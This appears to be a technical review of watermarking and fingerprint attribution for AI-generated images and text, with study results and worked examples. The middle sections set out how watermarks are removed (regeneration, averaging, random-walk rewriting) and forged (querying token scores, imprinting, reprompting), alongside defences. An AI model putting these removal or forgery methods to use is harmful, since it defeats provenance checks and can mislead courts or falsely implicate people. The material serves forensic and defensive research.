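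### Removing marks from images

Image marks usually survive everyday edits, as SynthID's developers found in their own tests. Ko and Kim report somewhat lower figures for their mark, which is embedded in the starting noise. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, their detector found the mark in 94% of images after heavy compression, 87% after cropping and 80% after both.

In regeneration, the image equivalent of paraphrase, another model adds noise to the picture and then removes it, which redraws the fine detail. Ko and Kim tried this at three strengths, with 100 images at each. Detectors found at most 10% of the marks from three systems that put the mark into the pixels or into the last step that produces them. For a fourth, TrustMark, detection fell from 85% at the mildest strength to 39% at the strongest. Detectors still found 93% to 95% of Tree-Ring's marks and 98% of Ko and Kim's own. A mark in the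 starting noise influences the composition of the whole picture, which probably explains why redrawing the detail leaves most of it intact.

The ranking changes when an attacker averages many marked images and subtracts the shared pattern. Tree-Ring reuses its pattern, so Ko and Kim could reduce its detection to between 2% and 4% with 100 or more images. InvisMark's pattern depends on the content of each picture, so all of its marks survived, although at most 5% had survived regeneration. A watermark's resistance to one attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another. Ko and Kim did not test SynthID, so their results can't settle the April dispute.

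### The argument that every mark can be removed

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that no watermark can survive every change that preserves quality. They assume that the attacker can judge whether an altered output is still a good response to the prompt. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the response good and that, when repeated, can turn any good response into practically any other.

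Such an attacker keeps making small changes to the output and undoes any that lower its quality. After enough steps, the output is close to a random draw from all good responses and no longer depends on the marked original. A detector with a low false attribution rate has to reject nearly all good responses, because almost none of them carry the mark, so it will almost certainly reject this one too. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which scheme the provider uses.

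The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If a prompt has only a few good responses, or if small changes can't get from one to another, the attacker may be stuck. Text with few good versions can't hold much of a watermark anyway. The attack could also take a very large number of steps, and a poor judge of quality would let the output deteriorate. Li and colleagues tested a broadly similar attack, which searches through candidate rewrites, and it did much worse than a single rewrite by a general language model. The argument rules out a permanent guarantee, but a mark is still useful for catching people who don't try to remove it or who try badly.

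### Forging a mark in text

To produce text that matches the key's pattern, a forger must learn something about that pattern. Li and colleagues tried two methods of forging green-list watermarks, with 100 forged passages in each test. In the first, the forger compares word patterns in collected samples of marked and unmarked text. The detector accepted at most 1% of these forgeries. In the second, the forger queries the generator and reads its token scores. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of these forgeries, and 47% to 64% of them also passed the quality check. The detector accepted no ordinary unmarked text in the same tests.

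The successful method worked whether the scheme used one seeding token or three. Extra seeding tokens hinder an outsider who counts words, but this forger queries the generator directly. A provider could block this particular method by never revealing token scores. Forgery also isn't always harder than removal in practice. When the forgers used the same stolen information to try to remove marks from lists seeded with three tokens, they removed none.

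### Copying a mark from a single image

A mark in an image's starting noise has a weakness that no key can fix, because a forger can recover the noise just as the examiner does. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* that the forger needs only one marked image and a diffusion model of their own. In reprompting, the forger recovers the noise and uses it to generate a new picture from a different prompt. In imprinting, the forger slightly changes an existing photograph until the same noise can be recovered from it. Either way, the examiner recovers noise that contains the provider's real mark, even though the forger hasn't decoded it.

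Ko and Kim tested the imprinting attack on 100 pairs of marked images and target pictures, with the detectors set to a 1% false-positive rate. The Tree-Ring detector accepted 92% to 97% of the forgeries, depending on how long the attack ran, and the Gaussian Shading detector accepted all of them. The forger used the same model as the provider, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is the most favourable case for an attack. This is also realistic when a provider publishes its model's weights, as Stability AI does.

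A stricter false-positive setting barely helps against forgery. Wang and colleagues tested the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++ at a false-positive rate of one in a million, and the detectors still accepted 92% to 97% of reprompted pictures and at least 99% of imprinted ones when the forger had the provider's model. The setting protects against marks that appear by chance, not copied ones. Both designs use a fresh pattern for each image, which defeats averaging, but a forger can still copy the mark from a single image.

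### Does a different model stop the forger?

A company such as Google keeps its image models private, so a forger has to recover the noise with some other model. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, derive a limit on how accurately this can work:

*D* ≥ *D*₀ + σ² · 2^(−2(*R* − *I*)).

*D* is the average squared error in the recovered noise, σ² is the variance of the noise and *R* is the amount of information the forger extracts, in bits per number. *D*₀ measures how much the two models disagree about which noise corresponds to a given image. The penalty for that disagreement is *I* = ½ log₂(1 + *D*₀/σ²). Suppose σ² = 1 and *D*₀ = 0.1. A forger who extracts one bit per number then has an error of at least 0.375, compared with 0.25 if the models were identical. The error never falls below 0.1, however much information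 the forger extracts.

The derivation assumes the noise follows a bell curve, and Lee and colleagues present it as an abstraction, not an exact description of how the noise is recovered. Even if the limit holds, it does not stop forgeries. A detector has to tolerate some error, or it would miss genuine images after compression, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. In *CSGuard*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to copy marks from images made by another model, Stable Diffusion XL. The detectors accepted 91% of the Tree-Ring forgeries and all of the Gaussian Shading forgeries.

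Lee and colleagues also propose using the error to detect forgeries, by comparing the recovered noise with the noise the provider originally used. One version of the test treats each as a long vector and measures the angle between them. This leaves image generation unchanged, but the provider must have the original noise or be able to rebuild it. Wang and colleagues, who were comparing the test with their own system, found that the angle version flagged 66% to 71% of reprompted forgeries made with a different model and 20% to 34% of those made with the provider's model. It also wrongly flagged at least 95% of genuine images that had only been blurred. A second version, which looks for local distortions, raised few false alarms but caught at most 29% of the reprompted forgeries.

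### Making the copy fail

Lai and colleagues try to prevent anyone without a secret matrix *A* from recovering the noise. Partway through generation, their software multiplies the unfinished picture *z* by *A* and stores the result, *y*. At each later step it replaces *z* with *z* − *A*⁺(*Az* − *y*), where *A*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *A*. This is the smallest change that makes *Az* equal to *y* again. The examiner applies the same constraint when running the process backwards. A forger without *A* can't apply it, so the forger's reconstruction drifts away from the steps that produced the picture.

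The constraint cut the acceptance rate for forgeries from 100% to 28% when the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1 against Stable Diffusion XL. The detector still recognised every genuine image, and generation took less than 1% longer. But the paper's success rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests only 32 images per test, so the true rate behind the 28% could be anywhere between about 15% and 45%. The protection also nearly disappears when the forger has a model from the same family, with the detector accepting 88% of forgeries for one version of Stable Diffusion and 94% for another. To protect picture quality, the constraint alters the generation path only slightly, so a forger with a matching model can reproduce the path closely without the matrix.

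Wang and colleagues instead tie the mark to what the picture shows. The PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++ use only the signs of the starting numbers, which leaves the sizes free. Their system, Tripwire-WM, first generates a draft picture, and a secret neural network condenses its content into 128 bits. The software encrypts this summary, writes it into the sizes, and generates the final picture from the marked sizes and the same signs. To write a bit, it either keeps a size or swaps it for its mirror image in the distribution, so that a size larger than 90% of the others becomes one larger than only 10%. The sizes still follow their usual distribution, and nobody without the key can tell the marked noise from ordinary noise.

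A forger who copies the noise also copies the summary of the original picture. Tripwire-WM's detector then finds a valid mark attached to the wrong content and returns "forged". It can also identify which image the forger copied. Other defences would reject the forged image as unmarked, so the provider would never learn of the attack.

When the forger had the provider's own model, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the imprinted photographs and flagged all of them. It accepted under 2% of reprompted pictures based on everyday captions and 11% to 13% of those based on prompts people had written for Stable Diffusion. No more than 1% of genuine images set off a false alarm, even after compression or blurring. The main drawback is that every picture must be generated twice, which takes 6 seconds instead of 3.

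The design has other weaknesses. The summary distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forgery that shows the same scene with a different person would pass. This is a serious gap in disputes about images of a particular person. The neural network also has to stay secret. When Wang and colleagues gave the forger a copy, the detector accepted up to 83% of the forgeries. An extra check stopped these attacks, but Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around it. They also assume that the forger can't query the detector, so a public service like Google's would have to limit how many images each person could submit.

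Ko and Kim's system, PP-Mark, adds a cryptographic proof. The system derives the mark from the prompt, the random seed, the model's name, the image size and the provider's secret key. The provider then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without learning the key, that the provider followed the marking rule. The proof covers a hash of the exact pixels, so it fails if a forger moves the mark to another picture. To keep the proof small, PP-Mark checks only 32 of 1,000 positions in the noise. If 125 positions are wrong, the check misses all of them 1.3% of the time, and if only 10 are wrong, about 72% of the time.

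When the examiner required the proof, PP-Mark accepted no forgeries in any test. Without the proof, a white-box attacker got 76% of forgeries past the detector on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11% on Stable Diffusion XL. Ko and Kim also report that PP-Mark's detector accepted fewer than 1% of images in the copying test, but the marks in that test came from Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading images. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a forger could copy PP-Mark's own mark.

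Ko and Kim estimate that each proof takes 17 seconds to issue. The proof is a separate 2.81-megabyte file and becomes invalid if anyone changes a single pixel of the image, so it is about as easy to lose as signed metadata. Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary signature is simpler and preferable when the examiner trusts the signer and only needs to know that an image is unaltered.

### Why signed metadata is hard to forge and easy to lose

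A forger can copy a signed record from one file to another, but the hash in the record will not match the new picture. Ko and Kim tested such signatures on 100 images. All 100 originals passed the check, and every signature failed it when moved to a different image. Nobody can work out the provider's private key from published images, however many they collect, so the attacks that succeed against watermarks don't apply.

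A forger could get a valid signature on a false record by stealing the key or persuading someone who holds it to sign. In another of Ko and Kim's tests, an authorised signer signed 100 images that lacked the watermark they were supposed to have, and all 100 signatures passed. A signature shows who made a statement about a file, but the examiner still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

Anyone can remove signed metadata by taking a screenshot. After Ko and Kim compressed or cropped the signed images, none of the signatures passed verification. Signed metadata can still help the victim of a forged watermark. If a forger adds a provider's watermark to a real photograph to pass it off as AI-generated, a photographer whose camera signed the original can present that file with its signed record, which the forger could not have created.

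## Building a fingerprint test for images

When an image has neither a watermark nor a signed record, the examiner has to rely on the model's intrinsic fingerprint.

### Where the traces come from

Most image generators compose a picture at low resolution, then enlarge it. Stable Diffusion, for example, composes a 512-pixel-wide picture on a grid 64 numbers wide, which a network called the decoder expands into pixels. Each enlargement, or upsampling, inserts new pixels between the old ones, and the network fills them in using the same small filters across the whole picture. If the filters treat new pixels even slightly differently from old ones, they leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. A Fourier transform shows this pattern as a grid of bright points. Researchers found such patterns in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that learns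 by trying to fool a second network, as Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fake or JPEG?*.

Enlargement also affects fine detail, such as hair or grass, which changes sharply from one pixel to the next and appears as high frequencies in the Fourier transform. The small grid can't hold all of this detail, so the decoder has to generate some of it, and the amount it generates at each frequency can differ from that in photographs. Newer diffusion models match photographs better than GANs did, and Grommelt and colleagues note that many detectors built for GANs fail on them. The remaining traces tend to be specific to one generator, which helps attribution but makes general detection harder. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (Dayal, Garg and Sen, 2026) cites earlier work linking these differences to the upsampler and to the noise scheduler, the rule for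 how much noise to remove at each step.

Other traces come from training rather than enlargement. A model learns the distribution of its training images only approximately, and the same errors recur in its outputs. For example, some GANs generated faces with eyes of two different colours. Diffusion models can also reproduce flaws in their training images, including JPEG compression artefacts.

Two models can leave different traces even if they are almost identical. Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained ten copies of one GAN on the same photographs of faces, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. Their classifier assigned images to the right copy, or to the real photographs, 99.14% of the time. When two copies had the same seed, it did no better than chance. The trace therefore depends on the final weights as well as the architecture.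 Coarse features also carry part of the trace, since a version of the classifier given images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels was still right 67% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, as Dayal and colleagues point out, so a fine-tuned model probably keeps most of its base model's trace. This would explain why the classifier built by Livne and colleagues mostly confused models from the same family with each other.

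### Enrolling the candidate models

An examiner enrols a model by giving the test reference images known to come from it. The full procedure has six steps.

1. The examiner lists the candidate models and generates or collects reference images from each.
2. The examiner matches the images across models, using the same prompts, image size, file format and compression.
3. Software converts each image into features, a list of numbers meant to capture the trace and ignore the scene.
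4. The examiner fits a decision rule that assigns features to models.
5. The examiner sets a rejection threshold, using images from models that played no part in step 4.
6. The examiner measures the error rates on images from prompts that no earlier step used.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, followed most of these steps for six text-to-image models. They gave each model the same 40 prompts, generated 150 images per prompt and saved all 36,000 as lossless 512 by 512 PNG files. They held out eight prompts for testing and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average accuracy was 92%, but the middle 90% of runs ranged from 88% to 96%. An examiner who tried only one split could easily report a figure several points too high or too low. PRISM has no rejection threshold, so it is a closed-set test.

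Setting a good threshold is difficult because the similarity scores of known and unknown sources overlap. In *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) treated each of ten recent generators in turn as unknown and enrolled the other nine. Their best configuration reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 74%, which is the chance that a random image from a known source scores higher than a random image from an unknown one. Guessing would give 50%. At this level of accuracy, a threshold strict enough to reject most unknown sources will also reject many correct matches, and the right compromise depends partly on the base rate.

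A disputed image has often passed through a social platform that compressed it, and *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) reports that such processing can shift attribution scores. If the file's history is known, an examiner can reduce this problem by processing the reference images in the same way.

### Tests that learn the file format or the subject

A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the model's trace. GenImage, a widely used benchmark, stores its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated images as PNG files. Grommelt and colleagues suspected that detectors trained on it had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression. They gave uncompressed photographs of faces to a detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images. The detector correctly classified 80% of them as real, and this rose to 95% when the same photographs were lightly JPEG-compressed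 and 100% when they were heavily compressed. Real photographs have no generator's trace for compression to remove, so the increase suggests that the detector treated compression itself as a sign that an image was real.

The mismatch can also distort conclusions about robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to improve when images were compressed, and traces the effect to GenImage's file formats.

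Image size can also reveal which model made an image. GenImage's eight generators produce only four sizes. Midjourney's images are 1,024 pixels wide and BigGAN's are 128. Of the other six generators, three produce images 512 pixels wide and three produce images 256 pixels wide. If each generator supplied equally many images, a rule that used only the size would always identify Midjourney and BigGAN and would be right a third of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

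Subject matter causes a similar problem. Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ImageAttributionBench*, gave 31 recent generators the same captions, covering ten kinds of subject. A standard network, ResNet-50, identified the right generator 89.7% of the time when its training images covered all ten. When it was trained on a single subject, such as cats or bedrooms, and tested on the others, its accuracy averaged 22.1%. The accuracy of DNA-Det, a method designed to recognise generator architectures, fell only from 92.9% to 71.3%. ResNet-50 must have relied heavily on how each generator draws particular things.

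*One for All* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) checked for this using pairs of GANs. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, separated a GAN that generates animal faces from one that generates human faces with an AUC of 100%. When two different GANs both generated animal faces, its AUC fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The paper's own test reached an AUC of 88% on the second pair.

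Matching the prompts doesn't remove differences in style, and an examiner may not want to remove them. According to Li and colleagues, the way a generator tends to depict particular content can be evidence of the source. But users can change the style by rewording a prompt. Dayal and colleagues test for this with ten versions of Stable Diffusion XL, some made for photorealism and others for Japanese-style animation. In some tests, they prompt the animation models for photographs and the photorealistic models for cartoons. A classifier that had only learned to associate each model with a style would fail on these images.

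### Averaged noise residuals

The earliest kind of feature came from camera forensics. Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every photograph, and examiners can recover it by averaging across photographs. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues tried the same method on image generators in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018).

A denoising filter *f* estimates the scene in image *Xᵢ*, and subtracting that estimate leaves the residual, *Rᵢ* = *Xᵢ* − *f*(*Xᵢ*). Marra and colleagues assume that the residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint *F* and random noise *Wᵢ*. The average of *N* residuals then approaches *F*, because the random part shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. To test a new image, the examiner correlates its residual with each model's fingerprint. This means shifting each pattern to an average of zero, scaling it to length one, and summing the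 products of matching pixels, which gives a value between −1 and 1.

This example uses invented numbers and images of only four pixels. Three reference images from model A have the residuals (3, −1, 0, −2), (−1, −2, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1, −2). Their average is (1, −1, 1, −1), an alternating pattern that is not apparent in any single residual. Model B's fingerprint, calculated the same way, is (1, 1, −1, −1). The disputed image has pixel values of 52, 47, 52 and 49, and the filter estimates the scene as 50 at every pixel, so the residual is (2, −3, 2, −1).

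The correlation with A is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1)/(√18 × 2) ≈ 0.94. The correlation with B is (2 − 3 − 2 + 1)/(√18 × 2) ≈ −0.24. The test attributes the image to A if 0.94 is above the rejection threshold. With four pixels, a correlation this high could easily occur by chance. In a real image, correct matches have much lower correlations because noise hides most of the fingerprint. Chance correlations are lower still, typically around 0.004 for a 256 by 256 residual with independent pixels.

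Marra and colleagues used 512 reference images per source. With two GANs, the AUC was 99.0% for one and 99.8% for the other. With 20 GANs and two cameras, the test identified the correct source 90.3% of the time. The main exceptions were two GANs that shared the same generator weights and differed only in whether they made faces male or smiling. The other GANs also showed some correlation with others of the same architecture.

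Averaging finds only patterns that stay in the same place from image to image. Yu and colleagues compared it with a trained network, using real photographs and images from four GANs. Averaged residuals identified the source correctly for 87% of face images but only 68% of bedroom images, while the network reached at least 98% on both.

### Frequency spectra

A Fourier transform can reveal a repeating pattern even if the pattern shifts position between images, because the strength of a wave doesn't depend on where it starts. PRISM applies the transform to each of an image's three colour channels and divides the result into 64 rings, from the broadest shapes to the finest detail. For each ring it records the average strength of the waves and a summary of their phase, which describes how they line up. This gives 64 × 2 × 3 = 384 numbers per image, down from about 1.6 million.

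The decision rule is linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of the 384 numbers that vary most between models relative to their variation within each model. It then assigns a new image to the model whose typical values best match the image's. Including phase raised the average accuracy by 3.23 percentage points.

The 92% average depends on which models were on the list. Two older ones, FuseDream and VQGAN-CLIP, were almost always easy to recognise, while about 30% of the errors came from mixing up DALL-E 2 and SANA. On four datasets from other researchers, accuracy ranged from 76% to 88%. Ricco and colleagues attribute the lowest scores mainly to mixed image sizes and lossy formats, which damage the spectrum. The highest score was on GenImage, where the giveaway sizes may have helped.

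### Features learned by a network

An examiner can train a network to find the distinguishing features instead of choosing them in advance. Yu and colleagues trained one on 100,000 images from each of five sources (real photographs and four GANs). The network reduces an image to 512 numbers, which are the image's fingerprint. It also learns 512 weights for each source, which are the model's fingerprint, and picks the source whose weights best match the image. It identified the correct source for 99.43% of face images and 98.58% of bedroom images.

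Nobody chose these features, so it is hard to know what they measure. Yu and colleagues checked whether the network was relying on visible flaws by testing it on the 10% of generated images that most resembled real ones. In the test with the ten copies of one GAN, its accuracy on these faces was 99.93%. But when other researchers tested the method on larger and more varied sets of generators, described below, it scored only 60% to 62%. Such a network also normally has to be retrained before it can recognize another model.

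### Distance from real images

*Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (Song and Itti, 2025) defines a model's fingerprint by how its images differ from real ones. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic pictures form a thin, curved surface among them, called a manifold. If *x* is a generated image and *x\** is the matching point on the manifold, the difference *x* − *x\** is the image's artefact. The model's fingerprint is the set of artefacts in all its images.

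The surface's curvature matters for finding *x\** because averaging two photographs of faces pixel by pixel gives a blurred double exposure, not a realistic picture. Song and Itti therefore train a network on real images to compress each picture into a short code and rebuild it. They measure the length of a path between two codes by how much the rebuilt picture changes along the way. The local measure of distance is *g* = *J*μᵀ*J*μ + *J*σᵀ*J*σ, where *J*μ and *J*σ describe how the rebuilt picture's mean and uncertainty respond to small changes in the code. They find the real images nearest to *x*, use *g* to locate their centre along the surface, and take that centre as *x\**. They then train a classifier to identify the source from *x* − *x\**.

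Song and Itti tested this on four datasets, each with roughly 8 to 18 generators. The datasets covered 27 architectures in all, mostly GANs and early diffusion models. Accuracy was 78%, 75%, 66% and 67%. This beat every earlier method they tried, including Yu and colleagues' network, but still meant naming the wrong generator for at least one image in five. Using ordinary straight-line distances instead lowered accuracy by one to six percentage points.

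They also trained the classifier on generators from one dataset and tested it on generators from another. The two versions of their method scored between 54% and 68%. The classifier can only return labels it has learned, so this test presumably measures how well it recognises a familiar architecture trained on different pictures. We can infer little from it about entirely new architectures. The method also needs the real images the generator learned from, or something close to them, and companies seldom publish their training images.

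### Models absent from training

New models appear faster than examiners can retrain their classifiers. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating attribution as a search. Its system, LIDA, keeps a database with a few labelled images from each generator, finds the one most similar to the disputed image and returns that image's label. To add a generator, the examiner adds labelled images from it to the database.

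LIDA first discards almost all of the visible scene. A computer stores each colour value as eight bits, giving a number from 0 to 255, and LIDA keeps only the three lowest bits. If all three are zero, it sets the value to 0, and otherwise to 255. For example, 200 becomes 0 and 201 becomes 255. A network trained on real photographs processed the same way then extracts features from the result. Wang and colleagues briefly adjust this network on the database images so that images from the same generator have similar features. They report accuracies measured after this adjustment, so adding a generator may still take some retraining, though much less than usual.

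The table shows how often LIDA's top match was correct. Real photographs count as one of the possible sources.

| Benchmark | Possible sources | Guessing | 1 reference image | 5 reference images | 10 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 9 | 11.1% | 40.4% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| WildFake | 11 | 9.1% | 50.6% | 55.4% | 62.3% |
| GenImage, broad groups | 4 | 25% | 77.5% | 86.1% | 88.7% |
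| WildFake, broad groups | 4 | 25% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 72.5% |

These results are far better than guessing but too weak to identify a model in a dispute. With a single reference image, LIDA recognised 97% of BigGAN's images but only 1.5% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of WildFake's 11 sources are merged groups, including one that combines DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The search is also closed-set, meaning it always returns a known source, unless the examiner adds a rejection threshold.

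File properties may also partly explain the GenImage results. A rule that used only size and format would score about 56% on the nine sources, slightly more than LIDA. With ten reference images, LIDA did best on BigGAN, real photographs and Midjourney, the three sources that such a rule would always identify. This doesn't prove that LIDA used those clues, but it scored much lower on better-matched images. When Li and colleagues tested it on ten generators given the same prompts, with ten reference images each, it was right only 18% to 22% of the time. They appear to have used the pretrained network without the final adjustment, which may explain part of the drop.

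Li and colleagues got better results from CLIP without extra training by taking features from the middle of the network. With ten reference images per generator, all on the same kind of subject as the disputed image, features from the middle layer identified the right generator 85% of the time. Features from the final layer, which mostly capture what the picture shows, did so only 29% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the choice and number of references. With two per generator, it was 46% if they showed arbitrary subjects, 66% if they matched the disputed image's subject, and 70% if each candidate generated new ones from a description of that image. With 100 matching references, it reached 96%. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) presents OmniDFA, a network trained to work from few samples. It scored 72% to 75% in Li and colleagues' test with ten references, even though its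 training data included some of the same families of generators.

Fei and colleagues designed a source verification test that can check a model it never saw in training. They built a simulator that compresses a real photograph and rebuilds it with a randomly assembled decoder. The simulator picks one of four ways to enlarge the picture at each stage and varies the number, type and order of the other operations. More than 1.6 trillion decoders are possible, and each should leave a slightly different trace on the same photograph. Without using any images from real generators, a second network then learns from the spectra of the residuals to place images from the same decoder close together and images from different decoders far apart.

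To check a named model, the examiner collects 100 images from it. The network scores how likely the disputed image is to share a source with each of them, and the examiner averages the scores. Fei and colleagues tested the target model against one other model at a time. The average AUC was 94.05% on a benchmark of ten generators and 83.05% on a second benchmark of nine. An earlier method for the same task scored 38% and 49%.

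The averages hide large differences between pairs of models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average AUC of 76%, with a standard deviation of 26 points across the other models. Version 1.4, a close relative that is also in the benchmark, was probably among the hardest to separate from it. An AUC also doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly accept an image at a particular threshold.

Unlabelled images could help set that threshold. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes a classifier that separates images made by one target generator, such as DALL·E 3, from those of all other sources. It struggled with newly released generators, but adding unlabelled images from the internet to its training data improved the results substantially, even though some of those images might have come from the target.

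Verification would suit the Tennessee case if investigators could still run the app. They could generate 100 images with it and compare them with the disputed ones, without knowing which model the app used. A match would be consistent with the plaintiffs' account of the app, but it would not establish whether the app used Stability AI's model. To determine that, investigators would need reference images from each Stable Diffusion release and from closely related models.

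## Building a fingerprint test for text

Language models differ in the words they choose, and an examiner can use those differences when a text has no watermark they can read. One approach is to train a classifier on sample texts from each candidate model. The other is to calculate the probability of the disputed text under each candidate and pick the model with the highest. The classifier needs only samples, but comparing probabilities normally requires the probability each candidate gives to every word of the text, and some companies don't release these numbers.

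### Training a classifier

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model. They trained an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, to identify the source using 10,000 answers from each, and kept the other 1,000 for testing. It identified the source of 97.1% of the test answers correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

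The choice of prompts mattered fairly little. In a similar test with four smaller open models, a classifier trained on answers to one collection of prompts identified the model correctly for 88% to 99% of answers to another. Sampling settings, which control randomness, mattered even less. When Sun and colleagues generated text from one model with different sampling methods, a classifier could hardly tell the methods apart, so changing these settings probably doesn't remove the model's fingerprint.

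To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers removed or shuffled parts of the answers and trained it again. Its accuracy was 95.1% without punctuation and formatting, and 88.9% with the words in random order. Formatting alone (headings, lists and bold type, with the words blanked out) gave 73.1%, and shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%. Most of the fingerprint is therefore in which words a model uses and how often. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often referred to the prompt with phrases like "based on the text". A much simpler classifier that only weighs the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time, and an examiner could show a court which phrases it had counted.

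Anyone can also learn which phrases identify a model. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) warns that a test with high accuracy on unmodified text may still fail on text rewritten to mislead it.

### What survives paraphrase and translation

Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite all the answers, then trained classifiers on the rewritten versions. The classifiers identified the original source 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. An examiner who trained a classifier only on original texts, and did not know that somebody had paraphrased the disputed one, should expect lower accuracy.

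A second study found that paraphrasing did much more damage. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, took one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and gave them 799 prompts. They measured four kinds of features in each answer:

- layout, with 25 counts such as headings, sentences and commas
- style, covering the range of vocabulary and the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech
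- wording, meaning the frequencies of words, word pairs and short runs of letters
- meaning, as a list of 1,536 numbers from an embedding model

A logistic regression, which adds up the features with a learned weight for each, then predicted which of the eight models had produced each text. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the text | Layout | Style | Wording | Meaning | All combined |
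|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Surface cues removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then surface cues removed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Removing surface cues meant cutting the first and last words (15 at each end for most answers) and stripping all formatting, capitalization, punctuation and emojis. With these cues removed, the combined features still did more than four times as well as guessing on paraphrased text. Wording was the strongest kind of evidence in every version. The "meaning" features fell from 66.0% to 50.9% when only surface cues were removed, so they must also capture some of the wording and layout.

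On paraphrased text, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source model with 91% accuracy, compared with 72% for Modarres and colleagues' classifier. Part of the gap arises because Modarres and colleagues tested eight models instead of five. Sun and colleagues also used a more powerful classifier and trained it on about 10,000 answers per model, compared with roughly 640. Its accuracy kept rising until they had about 10,000 answers. An examiner with a few hundred samples from each candidate model is closer to Modarres and colleagues' situation.

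### The length and kind of text

An examiner often has only a short extract. Modarres and colleagues tested extracts from long answers after the most severe treatment in the table. The classifier was right about 22% of the time with 50 words from the beginning or middle, and 27% with 50 words from the end. With the full answer, it was right about 50% of the time. The end was the most informative part at every length tested.

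The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the task. It was trained on three sets of prompts and tested on a fourth, which contained five kinds of task. It identified the source of 95% of arguments and advice, 88% of creative pieces and 85% of explanations, but only 36% of passages that the models had rewritten and 39% of summaries combined from several supplied notes. A model that must keep to someone else's content has less choice of words, which also weakens a watermark.

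These averages hide big differences between models. On the combined notes, the classifier recognised all 40 texts by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 15% of those by GPT-4.1. The figure for Claude would also be high if the classifier tended to answer "Claude" whenever it had little to go on. A model's recognition rate therefore has to be read together with how many texts by other models the test assigns to it.

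Knowing the prompt makes it easier to identify the model. Modarres and colleagues collected all eight models' answers to a prompt, averaged their "meaning" features and subtracted that average from each answer's features. This removes what the answers share because of the prompt. Accuracy rose to 49% on rewritten passages and 53% on combined notes. An examiner who has the prompt and can still run every candidate model could try something similar, but few people who receive an anonymous text know its prompt.

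The traces also exist in other languages. When the eight models answered in Persian or Chinese, classifiers trained in the same language were right 86% and 84% of the time, respectively. Classifiers did poorly when tested on a language they weren't trained on. One trained on English was right 39% of the time on Chinese, and one trained on Persian was right only 20% of the time on English. Sun and colleagues' good result with translation is consistent with this, because they trained their classifier on translated text. An examiner testing a disputed Persian essay should therefore collect Persian samples.

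### Comparing probabilities

The other approach uses the likelihood ratio directly. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so it also gives one to any finished text. To compare models A and B on a text with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the examiner calculates

log LR = Σₜ [log *p*ᴬ(*y*ₜ) − log *p*ᴮ(*y*ₜ)],

where *p*ᴬ(*y*ₜ) is the probability that A gives to token *y*ₜ after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. A positive total favours A and a negative one favours B. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which A gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, and B gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1. The ratios are 2, 0.8 and 5. Their product is 8, so the text is eight times as probable under A, and log LR = log 8 ≈ 2.08.

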